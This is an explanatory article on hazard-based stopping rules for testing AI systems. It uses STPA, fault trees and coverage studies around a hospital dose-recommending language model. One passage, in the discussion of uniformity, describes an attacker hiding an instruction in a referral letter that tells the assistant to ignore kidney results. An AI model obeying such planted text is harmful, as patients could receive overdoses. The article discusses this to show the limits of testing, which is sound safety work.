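# Hazard-based test adequacy for AI systems

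## Hazards, tests and the question of when testing is enough

Hazard-based test adequacy is a proposed rule for deciding when to stop testing an AI system. Testers start from a written list of hazards, the dangerous states the system could get into, and run tests until they have covered every hazard and seen its safeguard work. The list comes from methods that safety engineers developed for missiles, aircraft and nuclear plants. Older stopping rules are based on how much of a program's code, or of its possible inputs, the tests have reached.

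Testers need a rule for when to stop because they can always run another test, however many have passed. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra remarked in 1972 that testing can reveal bugs but can never show that none remain. *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy* (Zhu, Hall and May, 1997) traces the modern treatment of the problem to Goodenough and Gerhart, who argued in the mid-1970s that the central question of software testing is what makes a test adequate. A test adequacy criterion is a rule for deciding when a set of tests is sufficient. It can give either a yes or no, or a score between 0 and 1, which becomes a stopping rule once someone sets a threshold. Zhu and colleagues observed that testing without a criterion commonly stopped when the money or time ran out.

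### Counting code and counting inputs

Structural coverage is the share of a program's internal parts that the tests have activated. The simplest version, statement coverage, counts the statements that have run. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) illustrates it with two lines of code. The first divides z by x if x is greater than 1 and y is 0. The second adds 1 to z if z is 2 or y is greater than 1. A single test with x = 2, y = 0 and z = 4 runs both calculations (z becomes 2, then 3), so it achieves 100 per cent statement coverage. If the programmer had typed "or" instead of "and" in the first line, that test would have given the same result and would not have revealed the mistake.

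Aviation rules therefore require the most critical airborne software to meet a stricter criterion, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). Tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For the decision "A or B", three tests are enough: A true and B false, A false and B true, and both false. Changing A while B is false changes the outcome, as does changing B while A is false. For a decision with n inputs, MC/DC needs at least n + 1 tests, while testing every combination needs 2ⁿ. With 36 inputs, that is at least 37 tests compared with about 69 billion, which would take nearly 22 years at 100 tests a second.

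This kind of counting is of little use for neural networks. The code that runs a language model mostly performs the same multiplications for every input, so one question executes nearly all of it. What the model has learned is stored in its numerical weights. Researchers have tried counting neurons instead, treating a neuron as covered once a test raises its output above a threshold.

To measure input-space coverage, testers partition the possible inputs or situations into cells and calculate the share of cells that the tests have reached. For a car's camera, they might sort scenes by weather (clear, rain, fog), light (day, night) and four types of road. That makes 24 cells, and test drives in 18 of them give 75 per cent coverage. The figure is only as good as the partition. A low sun shining into the lens falls under "clear, day", so a single noon drive on the same type of road would cover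 that cell without testing the camera against glare.

Testers have to partition the inputs into groups because they cannot try every one. If a question to a language model is 20 tokens long (tokens are the words and word fragments in which such models process text), and only ten tokens would make sense at each position, there are still 10²⁰ possible questions. A test rig that asked a million of them every second would need about three million years. If any token from a vocabulary of 50,000 can appear at each position, the count is roughly 10⁹⁴. Camera inputs are more numerous still, since even a grey image of ten by ten pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, can take about 10²⁴¹ forms.

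Testing an input once is also not enough, because a language model samples its answer from a probability distribution. *User Beware*, a case series on dosing advice for patients with kidney impairment, cautions that repeating the same prompt can produce a meaningfully different answer.

### A question about a dose

One example is a hospital whose staff can ask a language model about drug doses. Such tools are already common. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant inside the record system of a European university hospital. In five months, 1,028 users had 14,910 conversations with it, mostly to summarize, retrieve information and draft notes. Replaying all those conversations would cover less than one part in 10¹⁵ of the 10²⁰ questions above. Dosing errors also occur in OpenEvidence, a tool that its maker claims almost two-thirds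 of US physicians use. *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (UW School of Pharmacy, 2026) reports that Jessica Bergsbaken and colleagues found mistakes in its recommendations for a heart drug, including a dangerously high dose.

A loss is an outcome that stakeholders will not accept, such as a patient's death or injury from an overdose in this example, or a leak of patient records. A hazard is a system state that leads to a loss under worst-case surrounding conditions. In the example, the hazard is an approved order for more of a drug than this patient can safely take. The order may do no harm if a nurse spots it or the patient happens to be robust. The hospital cannot count on either, but it can control which orders are approved. For this reason, the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) says that hazards should describe the system under analysis, whereas a loss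 may also depend on surroundings that the system's designers do not control.

The causes of a hazard occur earlier in the chain of events that leads to harm. *RxEval* (2026), a benchmark of medication recommendations by language models, includes case studies of GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.1-Pro, both since replaced by newer versions. Some of their answers did not account for facts stated in the record, such as an allergy. Others missed a necessary inference from the data, for instance that laboratory values pointed to impaired kidneys and called for a different prescription.

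A safeguard is a design feature or procedure meant to prevent a hazard or keep it from causing a loss. The hospital might install software that compares each order with the patient's maximum dose and blocks any order that exceeds it. Similar products exist. *Popular AI models get medication doses wrong, some dangerously* (Hughes, 2026) reports on a dose verification tool from the clinical AI company Doximity, though the research showing that it outperforms general-use models is Doximity's own.

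Analysts often list causes as hazards by mistake, which leads testers to miss cases. For example, "the model misreads a kidney result" is a cause, though it looks like a hazard. A tester who worked from it would try many kidney results but would never try the case in which the model reads everything correctly and the physician enters the dose for the wrong patient. Leveson and Thomas therefore tell analysts to keep individual components out of the hazards and look for causes in later steps.

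### The four steps of STPA

Those later steps belong to STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), which finds hazards by examining how each control action in a system could be unsafe. It treats accidents as failures of control, which can happen even when every component works as designed, if the components do harm together. *Safety Risk Management Methodologies (SRM)* (2024), guidance from ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, sets out the same four steps for aviation. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) applies them to an everyday app built on a language model.

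An analyst first defines the purpose of the analysis. For the dose assistant, this means writing down the loss (L-1, a patient dies or is injured), the hazard (H-1, an order for a dose above the patient's safe maximum stands approved) and the link between them. Negating the hazard gives the safety constraint that no order above the maximum may stand approved. The analyst can add a fallback constraint that if such an order is approved anyway, someone must detect it before the drug reaches the patient.

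The next step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who controls what, with commands running down and feedback running up. The physician controls the order, the order controls what the nurse gives, and laboratory results travel back up to the record. The assistant receives part of the record and recommends a dose. This analysis treats the recommendation as a control action, though it could also be seen as merely information for the physician. Leveson and Thomas consider such disputes mostly harmless, because an analyst who labels a command as feedback will find the same problems one step later, when examining what happens if feedback is wrong or late.

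The third step is to look for the contexts in which each control action could lead to a hazard. A control action can go wrong in four ways.

| Control action is... | Dose assistant | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| missing | gives no dose when a patient needs an antidote at once | none on the list yet |
| wrongly given | recommends the standard dose while the patient's kidneys are impaired | H-1 |
| mistimed | recommends a dose before a result showing kidney decline has arrived | H-1 |
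| of the wrong duration | not applicable, since a recommendation is a single act | – |

Each entry that can occur is an unsafe control action. A full entry names the controller, the action, how it goes wrong, the context and the hazard. The context matters most, since the standard dose is right for most patients but dangerous for this one. The missing antidote clearly threatens a patient but leads to no hazard on the list, which Leveson and Thomas treat as a sign that the list is incomplete. The analyst would therefore add H-2: a patient goes without an urgently needed drug.

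Leveson and Thomas call the four categories "provably complete". That claim covers the ways in which a given control action can be unsafe, but not the analyst's diagram of the system's controllers. If the analyst leaves out a controller, such as a vendor who replaces the model with a new version overnight, applying the four categories carefully will not correct the omission.

Finally, the analyst asks why an unsafe control action would occur and writes the answer as a loss scenario. For example, an assistant might recommend the standard dose for a patient with impaired kidneys. The patient's creatinine, a blood marker that rises as the kidneys fail, doubles overnight. The assistant receives the new value from the patient's record, but no one has yet entered a diagnosis of kidney failure, and it recommends the dose for healthy kidneys. The physician is in a hurry and enters that dose. In another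 kind of scenario, the recommendation is correct but something goes wrong afterwards, as when a physician reads a dose for the whole day as the dose for each injection.

### The same overdose as a fault tree

A fault tree is a diagram that works back from one unwanted event, such as the overdose, to the combinations of causes that produce it. The unwanted event is called the top event. Engineers devised the technique in the 1960s for the Minuteman missile. An AND gate means that all the events below it must happen, and an OR gate means that any one of them is enough.

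Let the top event be that a patient receives an overdose after the physician has followed the assistant. Directly below it sits an AND gate with two branches: the physician enters an excessive dose, and the dose check lets the order through. Each branch ends in an OR gate. The physician enters an excessive dose if either

- A: the assistant's answer disregards the kidney result, or
- B: the record gives the patient's weight in pounds as though it were kilograms, which more than doubles any dose calculated by weight.

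The dose check lets the order through if either B has happened, because the check reads its weight from the same record, or

- C: a member of staff overrides the warning.

The top event is (A or B) and (B or C), which simplifies to B or (A and C). A minimal cut set is a smallest combination of basic causes that is enough to produce the top event, and this tree has two, {B} and {A, C}. The wrong weight (B) is enough to harm the patient by itself, while an overlooked kidney result (A) does so only if someone also overrides the warning (C). NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) describes single-event cut sets as frequent weak links. This one would be easy to miss in the diagram, where the dose check appears to protect against both A and B. From the cut sets, a tester can see the need to plant a wrong weight in the record, and the designer can see that the check needs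 a weight from a different source.

The tree contains only what the analyst put there. It omits confusion between two drugs with similar names, so no cut set includes that fault. NASA states that the faults in a tree "are not exhaustive" and cover only those that the analyst judges realistic. The top event must also come from outside the tree. NASA's software engineering guidance requires a hazard analysis of the whole system before anyone draws a tree, and NASA concedes there that not all hazards in complex systems can be known in advance. The same guidance nonetheless describes a fault tree analysis of about 1,200 lines of flight and telemetry code for the spacecraft FIREWHEEL. The code had already been tested extensively, but the analysis found an unanticipated hazard that could have caused the loss of the spacecraft.

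### The proposal, and what it leaves open

Leveson and Thomas list test cases among the uses of loss scenarios. The proposal for AI goes further and treats testing as sufficient once every listed hazard has been tested and its safeguard has held. For the creatinine scenario, a tester would prepare a record with the doubled value and no diagnosis, ask for the dose many times, and see whether the assistant lowers it and, when it does not, whether the dose check blocks the order. If the assistant answered correctly every time, the dose check would not have been tested, and the tester would have to enter an excessive order manually.

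Basing test adequacy on hazards is attractive because a team can finish a list of hazards, while nobody can finish 10²⁰ questions. Leveson and Thomas recommend keeping the system-level hazards to about seven to ten. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, argues that without a systematic method developers cannot be highly certain that they have missed no significant risk. He cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects whose earlier discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This is a good reason to do the analysis. Whether it is also a good reason to stop testing once every hazard on the list has been covered depends on two things.

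One open question is whether hazard-based test adequacy solves the completeness problem or merely moves it from the inputs to the hazard list. List completeness is the degree to which the list contains the hazards the system really has. Even the length of the list depends heavily on judgement. For an app that recommends hiking trails, Hong and colleagues used a language model to derive 1,159 hazards from 145 losses, then merged them, under human supervision, into 50. A score of 100 per cent means something different for each list. Another question is within-hazard coverage, the degree to which the tests of one hazard represent all the ways it can arise. A test involving one patient with failing kidneys does not represent every such patient, so the problem of uncountable inputs recurs within a single hazard.

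Aviation software has a similar problem. Hayhurst and colleagues point out that tests can cover every written requirement and still miss behaviour that the requirements leave out. The remedy is to measure structural coverage after testing, since code that no requirement explains tends to show up as code that no test has run. Language models don't allow this second check, because a behaviour that nobody listed has no separate lines of code that could be found unexecuted.

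The other open question is whether an outsider can check the hazard list. The developer usually draws the system boundary, chooses the losses, writes the hazards and runs the tests. A regulator or hospital that receives the results can see whether each listed hazard has a passed test, but not whether a hazard was left off the list. STPA records how control actions lead to hazards and hazards to losses, so an outsider could trace those links to look for gaps like the missing antidote, provided the developer hands over the control structure as well as the finished list.

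Several kinds of evidence bear on both points. Theory can establish what the rule guarantees if the list of hazards is complete, and studies of older coverage measures show how well a high score has predicted the absence of faults. Demonstrations and trials show whether teams can turn hazards into tests and whether those tests find anything in AI systems. The most direct evidence on whether the list is complete comes from comparing what separate analyses of the same system missed, and from checking accidents and failed releases against the hazards people had written down beforehand. Audit practice gives some evidence of how much of this an outsider could detect.

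## What the hazard-based criterion guarantees in theory

A system that passes every test under the hazard-based criterion has safeguards that work, provided that the hazard list is complete, that the tests of each hazard are typical of all the ways it can arise, and that the testers judge the results correctly. These are strong conditions. With a precise definition of the criterion, testers can work out how much they can still conclude from a pass when one of the conditions does not hold.

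### A formal definition

Zhu and colleagues write a stopping rule as a function C(p, s, t), which takes a program p, its specification s and a set of tests t, and returns true or false. In hazard-based adequacy, the hazard list H takes the place of the specification. For each hazard h on the list, let Xₕ be all the possible tests that bring about its hazardous context, meaning a situation in which the hazard will arise or cause a loss unless a safeguard works. A set of tests T is adequate for H if, for every h in H,

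- T contains at least one test from Xₕ, and
- the safeguard holds in every test from Xₕ that T contains.

Without the word "every" in the second condition, a team could repeat a failed test until it passed and count only the pass. For the dose assistant's overdose hazard, a tester could finish by ordering ten times the normal dose for one patient and seeing the dose check block it.

The first condition has the same form as many existing criteria, including statement coverage, which Pachl and Zaks (1993) describe in *Computation in an algebra of test selection criteria* as a collection of sets of possible tests. The tester must run at least one test from each set. The second condition is less usual because it makes passing the tests part of adequacy. Zhu and colleagues note that conventional measures of adequacy do not depend on whether the program's outputs are correct, so a test set can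 reach every statement even if half its tests fail.

The definition also has the awkward consequence that removing a hazard from the list can only make the criterion easier to satisfy. A test set that is adequate for a long list stays adequate when someone shortens the list (leaving aside the results of tests that no longer count), and an empty list requires no tests. Statement coverage is harder to manipulate in this way because the program determines the list of statements.

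Some hazards may also be impossible to test. The dose assistant's vendor might one day install a model that recommends overdoses more often, but nobody can test a version that does not exist yet. Pachl and Zaks ignore any set that contains no possible test, so their definition would leave out this hazard without notice. Frankl and Weyuker (1988), in *An Applicable Family of Data Flow Testing Criteria*, dealt with the opposite problem. If a criterion requires tests of every path through a program, and some paths can never run, no test set is adequate. They call a criterion applicable only if every program has some test set that satisfies it. Ignoring a path that can never run is harmless, but a hazard that testers cannot test may still occur in a hospital, so it is sensible to report it as untested.

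### Stricter versions

One test per hazard is a weak criterion. A team can strengthen it by requiring tests of the more detailed items that STPA or a fault tree produces.

| Tests must cover every... | Example for the dose assistant | What may still go untested |
|---|---|---|
| hazard | a physician orders ten times the normal dose | overdoses that arise from kidney decline or a wrong weight |
| unsafe control action | the assistant recommends the standard dose for a patient with impaired kidneys | the various reasons why it might do so |
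| loss scenario | creatinine has doubled overnight and the record contains no diagnosis | other patients and other wordings that fit the scenario |
| minimal cut set | the assistant disregards the kidney result and a member of staff overrides the warning | combinations that are not in the fault tree |

Pachl and Zaks rank criteria by whether every test set that satisfies one also satisfies the other. On that basis, covering every loss scenario is stricter than covering every unsafe control action, which is stricter than covering every hazard. The ranking holds only if the analysis links every hazard to at least one unsafe control action, and every unsafe control action to at least one loss scenario. The analyst added the missing-antidote hazard late, and if nobody wrote a scenario for it, a team could test every loss scenario without testing that hazard. The ranking also requires the tester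 to force the unsafe recommendation whenever the assistant answers correctly.

Minimal cut sets have no fixed place in this ranking because they come from a different analysis. They add combinations of causes. A team that tests a disregarded kidney result and an overridden warning in separate tests has covered both causes but not their joint occurrence. Covering combinations can take more tests, as an example from Pachl and Zaks shows. In their test of a text editor's command, one parameter has six values and another has two. Six tests are enough to include every value, while covering every pair takes 12.

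A cut set is by definition enough to produce the overdose. If the tree is correct, a test that brings about every event in the cut set can pass only if a further safeguard exists outside the tree, such as a pharmacist who must countersign every override. Without one, the test fails and the hospital learns that it needs such a safeguard.

### What happens when a hazard is missing

*Toward a theory of test data selection* (Goodenough and Gerhart, 1975) proves that testing can demonstrate the absence of errors if the criterion is both reliable and valid. A criterion is reliable if a program that passes one adequate test set would pass all of them. It is valid if, for every error in the program, some adequate test set would reveal it.

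The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a program has passed an adequate test set but still contains an error. Since the criterion is valid, another adequate test set reveals the error. But since the criterion is reliable, the program must pass that set too, so the set cannot reveal the error.

Suppose that the dose assistant sometimes includes another patient's details in its answers, and that this hazard is not on the list. If the team derives all its tests from the list, no adequate test set contains a test for the leak, so the criterion is not valid. It is still reliable, which makes the gap hard to notice. If the leak is the only fault, every team that works from the list will pass the system, however carefully each chooses its tests. Their agreement is good evidence about the listed safeguards, but it doesn't show whether the list is complete. Zhu and colleagues cite a general result,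 published by Weyuker and Ostrand in 1980, that a criterion is either reliable or valid for any given program, because if no adequate test set can reveal a fault, they must all give the same result.

If testers may add tests of their own, the criterion becomes valid but unreliable. A team that thought to look for leaks would have an adequate test set that exposed the fault, while other teams would pass the system. This is an improvement for safety, since somebody now has a chance of finding the leak, but the result depends on who does the testing. A rule from Goodenough and Gerhart's own method would help. As Pachl and Zaks describe it, every test must satisfy at least one of the conditions that the tester has written down. Applied to hazards, the rule would require a tester who tries something outside the hazard list to add an entry for it.

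Testers must also be able to recognize a failure. *Testing Against Formal Specifications* (Bernot, 1991) treats the oracle, the means of deciding whether a test has passed, as a separate component of any testing theory. If testers look only at whether the dose check blocked the order, they could record a pass even when the screen shows another patient's name.

Other criteria have the same difficulty. Citing Howden (1976), Zhu and colleagues report that researchers soon recognized that no computable criterion is both reliable and valid, and turned to approximations. *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence* (Hamlet and Taylor, 1990) shows why a perfect set of categories is of no use to a tester. If a tester sorted inputs by both the output the program gives and the output it should give, one successful test from each category would prove the program correct. But to draw up those categories,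 the tester would already have to know where the program went wrong. Hamlet and Taylor write that the categories that expose unknown faults are "equally unknown".

Bernot therefore prefers to ask which hypotheses would let us conclude that a program is correct when it passes a test set. A team that assumes the program is correct needs no tests, while a team that assumes almost nothing about it must test every case. Practical test sets fall between these extremes, and the smaller the set, the more its users must assume. The hazard-based criterion allows small test sets because it assumes that the list of hazards is complete.

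### Listed and unlisted risk

The cost of a missing hazard is easy to calculate if the numbers are known. Let f be how often a hazard arises per use of the system, and q the probability that no safeguard stops it. If the hazards are rare and separate, the chance of harm per use is approximately

Σ f × q over the listed hazards + Σ f × q over the unlisted hazards.

Suppose the list contains 20 hazards, each hazard arises once in 10,000 uses, and each safeguard fails 1 per cent of the time. The listed hazards then cause harm in 20 × 1/10,000 × 1/100 of uses, or 2 in 100,000. One unlisted hazard that is just as frequent but has no safeguard adds 10 in 100,000. The total is 12 in 100,000, and five-sixths of it comes from the unlisted hazard.

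These figures are invented, but they show where extra effort would reduce harm most. If the team made all 20 safeguards ten times better, the total would fall only from 12 to 10.2 in 100,000. If it found the missing hazard and gave it a safeguard as good as the others, the total would fall to 2.1. An unlisted hazard could be a fifth as common as each listed one and still do as much harm as all 20 together. It may be too pessimistic to assume that the unlisted hazard has no safeguard, since a nurse might notice the problem by chance. But even if nurses caught four out of five cases, that hazard would still cause as much harm as the whole list.

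The test score would be 100 per cent in all of these cases. Comparing separate analyses gives some idea of how many hazards a list is likely to miss, but the criterion itself includes no estimate of that number.

For hazards on the list, the same arithmetic strongly favours the criterion. Hamlet and Taylor calculate that a program must pass about 4.6 million tests, drawn at random from normal use, to give 99 per cent confidence that it fails less than once in a million uses. A team that knows a hazard arises once in 10,000 uses can create it deliberately, and then has to show only that the safeguard fails less than 1 per cent of the time, which takes about 460 tests at the same confidence. Hamlet and Taylor criticise dividing inputs into categories as a way to gain confidence, but they make an exception for catastrophic failures, which may be too rare to turn up before it is too late. They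 argue that categories are the only way to attack these failures, and a fault tree is one way to construct the categories.

The saving depends on knowing that the hazard arises once in 10,000 uses. That rate has to come from hospital records or another source, because hazard tests create the situation every time and so cannot measure how often it occurs in use.

### How little one passed test shows

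The calculation above also assumed that each safeguard fails 1 per cent of the time. A single passed test is far too little evidence for this. If a safeguard fails with probability θ, the chance that it passes n independent tests in a row is (1 − θ)ⁿ. A tester can find the highest failure rate compatible with n passes at 95 per cent confidence by setting this expression to 0.05 and solving for θ.

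| Passes without a failure | Failure rate is below (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A safeguard that fails 95 per cent of the time still passes a single test 5 per cent of the time, so one pass rules out only safeguards that hardly ever work. Hamlet and Taylor make a similar calculation for a program whose inputs fall into 100 categories. If the program passes one test in each category, this gives high confidence only that it fails less than about 1 time in 25.

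The basic criterion requires only one test for each of the 20 listed hazards. If all 20 tests pass, the safeguards could still fail nearly 14 per cent of the time on average, which would put the listed risk at 28 in 100,000 instead of 2. Fifteen passes per hazard, or 300 in total, would show that the average failure rate is below 1 per cent, but the results would still be consistent with one safeguard failing 18 per cent of the time. The team needs about 300 passes per hazard, or 6,000 in total, to show that each safeguard fails less than 1 per cent of the time.

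All these figures assume that the trials are independent and that the tester picks them at random from the cases in which the hazard arises. Asking about one patient 300 times does not meet this condition. It shows how often the model's sampled answer is wrong for that record and wording, but gives little information about patients with other illnesses or physicians who phrase the question differently. The tester needs 300 different cases, in roughly the mix the hospital would see.

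### The uniformity hypothesis

A team that tests a system on three patients with failing kidneys and then stops is relying on what Bernot calls a uniformity hypothesis, not on statistics. This is the assumption that if a program behaves correctly for one case in a group, it does so for every case in the group. Here the group is Xₕ, the set of all tests that bring about hazard h, and the team is assuming that a safeguard that works in one of these tests will work in all of them.

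Bernot concedes that this may seem unreasonable, but argues that testers already depend on such assumptions and do better to state them. Gaudel's *Testing can be formal, too* likewise describes choosing a finite test set as adding further hypotheses about the program. *Situation coverage* (Alexander, Hawkins and Rae, 2015) applies the idea to autonomous robots. When testers treat two situations as equivalent, they are claiming that the robot will behave the same way in both, or at least fail the same way.

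The claim is plausible for the dose check. If the software blocks 500 milligrams when the limit is 400, the same line of code should block 600. But even simple programs can violate the hypothesis. Bernot describes a short program that manages a stack, a pile of items in which only the top one is accessible. The program returns the wrong top item only when exactly one item has been added since the last removal. A natural-looking set of checks that inspects the height of the stack and then removes the items one at a time never produces that sequence.

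Testers have much less reason to expect uniformity from a language model. No line of its code handles patients with impaired kidneys, so the analyst's category may not correspond to anything in the model. Within the same hazard, an assistant could pass a test in which the record names kidney failure and fail one in which it has to infer the condition from laboratory values, as some models failed to do in *RxEval*.

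Sampling causes a more basic difficulty. Pachl and Zaks assume that tests are repeatable, and Gaudel (2017) lists determinism among the assumptions that a tester can feasibly make about a system. A model that samples its answers satisfies neither assumption. The team can weaken its claim from "the safeguard holds" to "the safeguard fails less than 1 per cent of the time", but it then needs the 300 tests again. If the vendor later replaces the model, the team needs a new reason to think that the old results still apply.

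Alexander and colleagues suggest that testers might defend a uniformity hypothesis using experience of what has caused trouble in similar systems, an abstract model of how the system works, or a systematic breakdown of its environment. But they doubt that experience with older systems will carry over well to autonomous robots, which resemble neither humans nor traditional software. The same doubt applies to language models. The most practical response in the hospital is probably to rely on the dose check rather than the model for as much of the safeguarding as possible, because uniformity is easier to defend for the dose check.

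Adversaries challenge the hypothesis in a different way, because they look for the exceptions. A safeguard that fails in 1 case out of 1,000 has a 74 per cent chance of passing 300 random tests. An attacker who can make 3,000 random attempts has a 95 per cent chance of getting past it at least once, and one who learns from each attempt will probably need fewer. In the hospital, an attacker might hide an instruction in a referral letter, telling the assistant to ignore kidney results. A failure rate is the wrong quantity to measure against an attacker, because it is an average over the cases that normally occur, whereas the definition of a hazard refers to the worst surrounding conditions.

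Gaudel writes in her lecture slides that if the system under test can be "any demonic system", there is no sensible way of testing it. She means the system rather than its users, but an attacker who controls the input can create much the same difficulty. The team must then either restrict what the attacker can do or show by some means other than random testing that the safeguard holds.

### Has the problem only moved?

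The best defence of the criterion is that people can argue about a hazard list, because it is finite and readable and links each hazard to a named loss. Leveson and Thomas point out in the *STPA Handbook* that analysts can therefore rank their results by the losses involved. A hospital could run 3,000 tests on overdoses and 30 on a hazard that wastes a physician's time. The handbook also recommends a short list, partly because omissions are harder to see in a long one. A nurse who read the dose assistant's two hazards could object within a minute that neither concerns confidential records, an omission that would be much harder to notice in a million prompts.

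The structure of the analysis can also help reviewers find gaps. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, sorts loss scenarios into four classes, each with fixed wording. In one class, a controller gives an unsafe command despite having correct information, and in another, its information is wrong. The other two cover commands that go wrong on the way to the controlled process and processes that do not respond properly to a sound command. A reviewer can check whether the analyst has filled in each class for every control action.

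Thomas illustrates the method with the crash of Mars Polar Lander. As the spacecraft descended to Mars, its legs unfolded as planned, causing a vibration within the design limits. The footpad sensors passed this to the computer as a brief signal. The computer interpreted the signal as a landing and shut down the engines, as its specification required, and the spacecraft hit the ground at about 80 kilometres an hour. The software lacked a requirement to keep the engines on unless there was an active indication of landing. According to Thomas, the safety assessment overlooked this because it relied on methods that look for failures, including fault trees. Using his template, the analyst considers a case in which the computer shuts off the engines in the air even though the landing sensor correctly indicates that the spacecraft is still flying. An analyst who then asks what would prevent this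 is likely to notice the missing requirement.

The example benefits from hindsight. Hamlet and Taylor compare categories drawn up around a known fault to an archer who shoots first and paints the target where the arrow lands. Thomas, however, reports that his method frequently caught previously unknown flaws in real-world trials, though it needs more steps and rules that take longer to teach. These trials are better evidence than a reconstructed accident, but they don't show that the method finds every gap.

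The objection to this defence is that a readable list helps only if a reader knows something its writers did not. Alexander and colleagues warn that testers may share the developers' mistaken assumptions and so write tests that miss the resulting faults. They imagine a delivery robot that swerves off an icy road to avoid a crash. It plans to stop on the grass, but the grass is covered in snow and it slides towards a group of children. Nobody had thought to include snow on the grass in the requirements, so the robot could have passed a test of every one of them. A reviewer from a snowy country might have spotted an omission that the designers' colleagues might well have missed.

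Readability also conflicts with strictness. Seven hazards are easy to discuss, but a single hazard may cover thousands of very different cases. Testing every loss scenario covers each hazard more thoroughly but makes the document much longer. Few reviewers would notice what was missing from a list as long as Hong and colleagues' original 1,159 hazards. A team can keep both a short list for argument and a long one for testing, as long as someone checks that each hazard on the short list has enough corresponding entries on the long one.

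In Hamlet and Taylor's simulations, random tests were at least 80 per cent as effective at finding a failure as tests by category when the categories were chosen without regard to where failures were likely. Testing by category had a clear advantage only when it concentrated tests where the program was likely to fail. Hazard analysis tries to do this, so it has a better theoretical justification than dividing inputs by weather or type of road. But the advantage depends on correctly identifying where failures are likely. In one simulation, tests by category were clearly better than random tests when at least 1 in 100 of the categories hidden from random testing always failed, and worse when only 1 in 1,000 did.

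The criterion therefore moves part of the completeness problem from the test inputs to the hazard list, where clinicians and regulators can help programmers identify which dangers exist. Testers still have to judge whether the inputs represent each danger, but they can do this one danger at a time. This is progress if reviewers bring independent knowledge and testing reopens whenever they find a gap. The criterion is also useful for more than deciding when to stop testing because, as Goodenough and Gerhart noted, the analysis needed to define reliable tests can expose mistakes in a program's design and specification.

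None of this quantifies the unlisted risk, but experience in use can. *Formal Methods for Software Testing* recommends making hypotheses explicit because they then show what further proofs, tests or instruments a system needs. Here the hypothesis is that the list is complete, so a hospital could log harmful events that match no entry. If it recorded none in 30,000 typical uses, it could be 95 per cent confident the unlisted risk was below 10 in 100,000, assuming that staff would recognize such an event. At the rate of use in the European hospital that Yuksel described, this would take about ten months. Establishing with the same confidence that the risk was below 2 in 100,000, the level of the listed risk in the example, would take 150,000 uses and more than four years, and the vendor would have to leave the model unchanged throughout.

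## What studies of coverage found, and what safety rules require

Hazard-based adequacy competes with coverage measures that engineers have used for decades. Researchers usually test a coverage measure by planting faults in a program and counting how many the tests find. These experiments have given mixed results for ordinary code and mostly poor ones for neural networks. Safety rules nevertheless require coverage, as well as tests of hazards.

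### Tests generated to cover code

In *The Risks of Coverage-Directed Test Case Generation*, Gay, Staats and colleagues studied seven systems. Four were avionics programs from Rockwell Collins, one was a NASA model of a space shuttle docking with the International Space Station, and two were parts of an infusion pump, a device that delivers drugs to patients. They made 250 faulty copies of each system, called mutants. Each mutant had one small change, such as a wrong operator or variable.

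A tool then generated tests to satisfy a coverage criterion. For each item to be covered, it searched for a counterexample to the claim that no input could cover the item, and the counterexample became a test. The researchers removed redundant tests and compared the remaining ones with random tests of the same total length. Without equal lengths, a criterion could look good merely because it required many tests. The table gives their median results for MC/DC, the strict aviation criterion, when testers look only at a program's outputs.

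| System | MC/DC coverage reached | Faults found by tests generated for MC/DC | Faults found by random tests of the same size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cockpit display, part 1 | 100% | 18.6% | 36.0% |
| Cockpit display, part 2 | 95.3% | 79.8% | 86.0% |
| Flight guidance, vertical | 100% | 59.3% | 78.2% |
| Flight guidance, lateral | 100% | 79.8% | 93.4% |
| Shuttle docking | 91.9% | 23.3% | 2.0% |
| Infusion pump, prescriptions | 92.4% | 31.6% | 11.3% |
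| Infusion pump, alarms | 91.3% | 40.5% | 14.6% |

On the first cockpit program, the generated tests achieved full coverage but missed four-fifths of the planted faults. Random tests found almost twice as many faults as the generated tests. The gap was wider for decision coverage, a weaker criterion that requires each decision to be true at least once and false at least once during testing. Tests generated for it found 13.1 per cent of the faults in the same program, compared with 32.2 per cent for random tests.

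The main reason was masking, in which a test exercises a faulty condition but a later step cancels the effect before it reaches an output. The tool's tests were often only one or two steps long and left most inputs at their default values, so many effects never reached an output. Random tests ran for up to ten steps and varied every input. Under a stricter criterion, which also requires a path from each condition to an output, the generated tests found 90.5 per cent of the faults in the first cockpit program, compared with 83.5 per cent for random tests of the same size.

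Random testing failed badly on the docking software because much of that program runs only after a particular sequence of events. This supports the case for hazard-based tests, which also aim at situations that chance would rarely produce. But the targeted tests still missed more than half of the planted faults in all three systems where they beat random testing.

Coverage worked better as a check on tests generated by other means. When Gay and colleagues generated random tests first and then used coverage to choose among them, the chosen sets were rarely worse than purely random ones and found up to 13 per cent more faults. They recommend using coverage this way, to find what a set of tests has missed. The same may be true of a hazard list. If a team writes only the minimum test for each entry, its tests could be as thin as the tool's. Testing widely first and then consulting the list would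 show the team which hazards it had overlooked.

Results from other studies differ on how much coverage matters. Gay and colleagues cite two of these studies. Namin and Andrews found that tests with higher coverage tended to find more faults, but Inozemtseva and Holmes found only a low to moderate correlation once they controlled for the number of tests.

### Planted faults and real ones

The infusion pump software also had an older version with ten real faults, several of them dangerous. Under certain conditions, the pump could start an infusion with an empty drug reservoir. If someone stopped the infusion while a patient was receiving an extra dose on request, the pump skipped the lockout period that should have followed, so the patient could request another dose as soon as the infusion restarted. The alarm software missed any alarm condition that occurred during its first step.

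On the prescription software, MC/DC tests found nearly three times as many planted faults as random tests but did worse on the real faults. Only 1.8 per cent of the MC/DC tests failed on the real faults, compared with 27.3 per cent of the random ones. These percentages count failed tests because all the real faults were in one program and the researchers could not tell which of them had caused a given failure. They can't be compared with the percentages of planted faults found, but the change in ranking is still striking.

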